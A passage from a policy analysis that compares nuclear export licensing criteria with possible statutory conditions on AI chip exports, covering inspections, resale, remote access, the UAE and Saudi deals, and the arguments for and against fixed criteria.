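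The NRC can measure a buyer's security against the IAEA's published recommendations. Chip exports have no accepted international standard, so Congress or BIS would have to write one. Private security auditors already examine data centers for companies, so they could then do much of the checking if the license gave them a right of entry. The January 2026 rule requires only that the applicant describe the buyer's physical security. GAO found that 21 of 55 American visits to foreign nuclear sites revealed shortcomings, which is a good reason to want more than a description.

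Another approach is to let an American company run the site. The think tank IFP recommends including American-operated cloud services in government-backed export packages. For partners that worry about American control, it also recommends confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it. This protects a customer's secrets from the data center's operator but makes a banned use harder to detect. A license that required strong confidentiality and close monitoring of use would need to specify how an operator could provide both.

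### Resale and remote access

Criterion 4 would be fairly easy to apply to chip resale. American export law already covers chips after their first sale, and a foreign company that transfers them without a required license is liable. Nvidia and server manufacturers are generally responsible for what resellers do only if they know that diversion is planned, though they may not deliberately avoid finding out. Criterion 4 would also require each new owner to accept the license conditions before receiving the chips.

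This works only if the seller knows who the new owner is. Avellar and Grunewald rated thorough checks on buyers as moderately effective, but the checks happen before delivery, so they cannot reveal a later change of owner. The recent record is poor. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. A Senate Banking Committee (2026) letter states that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024, and cites reports that the Justice Department is investigating it for diverting chips to China. Megaspeed bought openly and on a very large scale, so better paperwork alone might not have shown whether it was diverting chips.

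CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified two American buyers with Chinese owners. A sale within California is not an export, so export license criteria would not apply to it. The nuclear criteria also apply only to exports, but American nuclear plants need NRC licenses, while data centers need no comparable license.

The nuclear wording fits remote access worst, because a data center in Malaysia can serve a company in Shanghai without moving a chip. As of July 2026, BIS did not regulate cloud access directly, but it could restrict remote users as a condition of a chip license. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS wider authority. The cloud provider would have to do most of the checking, since it has the customer records and bills. An auditor could compare those records with the license. But a customer might spread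 its work over several providers, so providers would need to share information, as banks do about fraud.

A trained model is the closest counterpart to the plutonium "produced through the use" of an export. A law could treat the model's weights as such a product and require American consent before the buyer sent them abroad. But inspectors could not count the copies, and a copy would still work even if the United States took back the chips. Criterion 5 has no close counterpart, because a trained model needs no step like reprocessing before it can be used. Criterion 6 would correspond to controls on chip designs and chipmaking equipment.

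### All of a country's large data centers

A chip version of Section 128 would set conditions for every large data center in the buyer's country, including those that use Chinese chips. A country that runs its banks and online shops on American chips can give its other chips to its army, and inspecting the American chips would not reveal this. The same reasoning applies to the uninspected enrichment plant in the imaginary Norland.

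Section 128 covers even a university laboratory, but nobody could inspect every room with a few servers, so a chip law would need to set a minimum size for the sites it covers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that governments require large providers to report where their data centers are, and use inspections to keep the reports accurate.

No one has a right to make such inspections abroad today. Intelligence agencies can probably find most of the largest sites from satellite images, because these sites draw as much power as a city, but the images do not show who is using the chips. Foreign governments would also ask whether the United States would open its own data centers in return. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states addressed the same question about nuclear inspections by offering selected civil facilities for inspection.

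Section 128 exempts China, the main target of American chip controls. Few in Congress would accept a Chinese assurance about military use, however it was worded. Nuclear-style criteria are better suited to countries such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. These are not the users the United States fears, and they may want American chips enough to admit inspectors.

| Nuclear criterion | Chip version | Who could check it in 2026 | How well |
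|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Chips stay at licensed sites | BIS; chipmakers, through signal delays | Well for large diversions from working data centers, poorly in transit |
| No explosive use | No work on weapons of mass destruction or for foreign military intelligence | Cloud providers and intelligence agencies | Poorly |
| Physical security | Sites protect chips and models to a set standard | Private auditors, if the license lets them in | Fairly well, once a standard exists |
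| Consent to retransfer | US approval of resale and remote users | Exporters, cloud providers and BIS | Fairly well for open buyers, poorly for hidden ones |
| Safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities | Reports and inspections for all large data centers | Nobody has access | Satellites can find large sites but not show their use |

### Security terms of the Gulf deals

The United States has already negotiated similar conditions with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, mostly through companies. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) reviews four of these deals using public sources.

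The strictest terms came with Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Emirati AI company, in April 2024. The companies signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, it binds only the two companies, though both governments helped shape it. G42 promised to follow American export law, guard against diversion and screen out Chinese customers. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. In September 2024 the US government approved advanced chips for a site in the UAE that Microsoft operates, with limits on access and use.

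Microsoft and G42 have not published their agreement, but it appears to cover only systems that Microsoft runs, not G42's other data centers. It therefore resembles item-specific safeguards.

The deals of May 2025 were much larger. Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About 100,000 of these would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Malay Mail (2025) reported that G42's share alone would be three or four times the computing power previously available to the country, and that opposition to the agreement was growing within the US government. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company HUMAIN planned to start with 18,000 Nvidia chips in data centers it would run itself.

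Chavez expected licenses for both countries to ban Chinese technology and personnel, require activity logs and audits, and give the United States a right of inspection. These terms were still expectations as of October 2025, when the UAE had a general framework with the American government on AI cooperation but no published agreement like Microsoft's for the new campus, and Saudi Arabia had neither. In November 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it had authorized G42 and HUMAIN to each receive chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements.

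None of the nuclear agreements that GAO reviewed gave the United States an explicit right to inspect physical security, so an agreement that included one for chips would go further. If the Gulf states did accept such a right, a likely reason is that they had few other places to buy so many chips.

The two countries' nuclear agreements differ in a similar way. The UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing in 2009, while Saudi Arabia has refused such limits. Hussain (2026), in *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, writes that the UAE has the Gulf's only export control system for dual-use goods. Hussain proposes that the UAE accept location tracking and report on the chips it has received, and that the size of later shipments depend on its compliance. The NRC considers a buyer's past conduct in much the same way, but BIS is not required to do so for chips. A fixed criterion could make that review mandatory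 and apply the same terms to both countries.

### The case for fixed criteria

Supporters of fixed criteria can argue that executive policy on chips changes too often, that a law would bind the executive, and that officials can check whether its conditions are met.

The US government's reversals on the H20 and H200 in 2025 show how quickly policy can change. FDD (2025) noted that a US Attorney in Texas had described the H200 as "the building blocks of AI superiority". Khawam adds that the H20 reversal gave China a tactical opportunity: its government discouraged purchases, perhaps partly to press for better chips, and the US administration then offered better ones.

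The objection to fixing criteria in statute is that a change in policy may be an improvement. If Chinese companies learn to make a chip as good as the H200, a ban on selling it loses much of its purpose, and BIS can respond within weeks. Congress is slow to correct even known mistakes. For example, Section 128 still relies on a type of resolution that the Supreme Court ruled out in principle in 1983. Fixed criteria therefore best suit conditions that would remain useful whatever chip is on sale, such as a right to inspect.

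Congress has previously set export controls by law that presidents could not undo on their own. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1999, it moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's stricter system because of worries about technology reaching China. The rule lasted until Congress loosened it in another defense act more than a decade later.

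The nuclear criteria left the executive branch considerable discretion. Presidents postponed the reprocessing criterion for Euratom for fifteen years, and the Energy Department avoided the criterion on sensitive technology by reading a definition narrowly. Chip criteria would be easier to evade in one respect, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual judicial review. Someone who believed that BIS had licensed an ineligible buyer might be unable to challenge the license in court. The record of the arms sales law is also discouraging, since members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to block sales under it, by Khawam's count, and none has succeeded. A chip law would bind more firmly if it also provided for an outside check, such as a separate agency's finding or a right to sue.

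Whether officials can check the conditions depends on which conditions Congress chooses. They can confirm a chip's performance and, increasingly, its location, but not its use. Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, who found "significant verification challenges" in the January rule's certifications, partly because a buyer can redirect chips once they are in China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations goes further, arguing that no policy can both permit sales to China and be enforceable. His argument is persuasive for China, where American inspectors cannot expect free access, but less so for a country that has agreed to admit them.

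### The case against

The most obvious difference between chips and reactors is that no treaty or inspectorate covers chip exports. Criterion 1 is short because it refers to safeguards that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires and the IAEA carries out. A chip law would have to define the inspections and find someone to conduct them. American Action Forum, a policy institute, also lists uneven enforcement among allies as a continuing weakness of export controls.

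Inspections do not strictly require a treaty. A license can require the buyer to admit BIS or an approved auditor, and the buyer's government can consent in a short agreement. American teams already visit foreign nuclear sites by consent, though they have reached some important sites late or not at all. Without an inspectorate, the criteria are workable for a few dozen very large data centers but much less so for thousands of small buyers.

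Chips also have many lawful uses. The same chips can train both medical and military models, whereas a nuclear weapon has no civil use. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has nevertheless compared selling chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Civil reactors are a closer comparison, but the ways to misuse a reactor are few and well understood. A rule strict enough to prevent every harmful use of chips would also block many harmless uses.

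Supporters can answer that the criteria need not mention use and can instead limit where chips go, who owns them and how many a country receives. Such rules are easier to enforce, but they also block harmless uses. A hospital in a country that refused inspections would go without American chips, just as Section 128 can deny fuel to a power station because another plant in the same country is not inspected.

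Performance limits age quickly, whereas the properties of uranium-235 are the same as they were in 1978. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reports that better methods halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability about every eight months. The AI OVERWATCH Act would freeze its technical limits for at least 24 months. If the trend continued over that period:

2^(24 ÷ 8) = 8

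The same number of permitted chips could then train eight times as many models of the original standard. The best chips would also have improved, so the frozen limit would look too loose given what a chip can do, and too strict compared with ordinary chips.

Congress could let the limit rise as chips improve, for example by setting it at a fixed fraction of the performance of the best chip on sale in the United States. Officials could still calculate it exactly. But such a limit would preserve only the American lead, and buyers could get ever more powerful chips. Congress would have to decide whether it was trying to control the size of that lead or the absolute performance of exported chips. The other conditions, such as inspection and consent to resale, do not become outdated as chips improve.

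Finally, rivals may supply what the United States refuses to export. O'Bagy, of the industry group TechNet, warns that new controls could harm American companies and speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. Egan, who favors safeguards, also cautions that restrictions can alienate allies, some of which already want non-American computing. In the nuclear trade, buyers turned to Germany and France, which did not adopt full-scope safeguards as a common rule until 1992.

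For now, the chip market gives buyers less choice. Khawam put the sales that the January rule could allow at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. That implies Chinese output of roughly 450,000. By BIS's performance measure, a Blackwell B200 is worth about 2.3 H200s, so the UAE's planned imports alone would come to:

500,000 × 2.3 = 1.15 million H200-equivalents a year

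China could not have matched that order with two years' production, even if it had exported everything it made. The United States is therefore in a strong position to set conditions, at least for the largest buyers. China is investing close to $100 billion through one state fund to change this, so the objection will probably become stronger. The United States therefore has reason to negotiate inspection rights early, while buyers still have cause to accept them, and to seek other suppliers' agreement sooner than Congress did with reactors.

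### Checkable facts and restated judgments

Much of the disagreement over fixed criteria concerns two kinds of condition. Some describe a fact that an official can look up, measure or inspect. Others require the official to make the same judgment that an agency would make without any criteria. The table pairs examples of each, several of them from the January rule and the Senate bill.

| Subject | Checkable fact | Restated judgment |
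|---|---|---|
| Performance | The chip scores below 21,000 | The sale will not reduce the American lead |
| Supply | Exports stay below half of American sales | The sale will not harm the American industrial base |
| Buyer | No company from a listed country owns more than 10 percent | The buyer will never support a foreign military, even indirectly |
| Location | Every chip answered a location check this month | The risk of diversion is acceptable |
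| Security | An approved auditor inspected the site this year | The site is secure |

A condition in the middle column leaves BIS no discretion. If the chip scores 22,000, BIS cannot license it, and anyone with the specifications can check whether BIS complied. A condition in the right-hand column is worded as a fixed criterion, but an official who favors a sale can nearly always find that it is met. For example, requiring BIS to find that a sale "will not adversely affect national security" adds a signature and a written analysis to a judgment BIS already makes.

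Factual conditions have a weakness too, because each one is a proxy for what Congress cares about. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall just within an earlier limit. An ownership test can miss a company that takes instructions from a government that owns none of its shares. Judgments are harder to design around because an official can consider anything suspicious.

The 1978 Act required both a security judgment, which it left to the executive branch, and findings on listed criteria, which it left to the NRC. Some of those criteria, such as the one against explosive use, also require a prediction, but the NRC can at least check that the buyer's government has made a specific promise. In the AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced, three of the four certifications restate judgments, the fourth, about the buyer, is partly a judgment, and a single official would make all four. A chip law closer to the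 nuclear model would leave the national security judgment with the departments that make it now and have a separate body confirm the location, ownership and inspection record of the chips the buyer already has.
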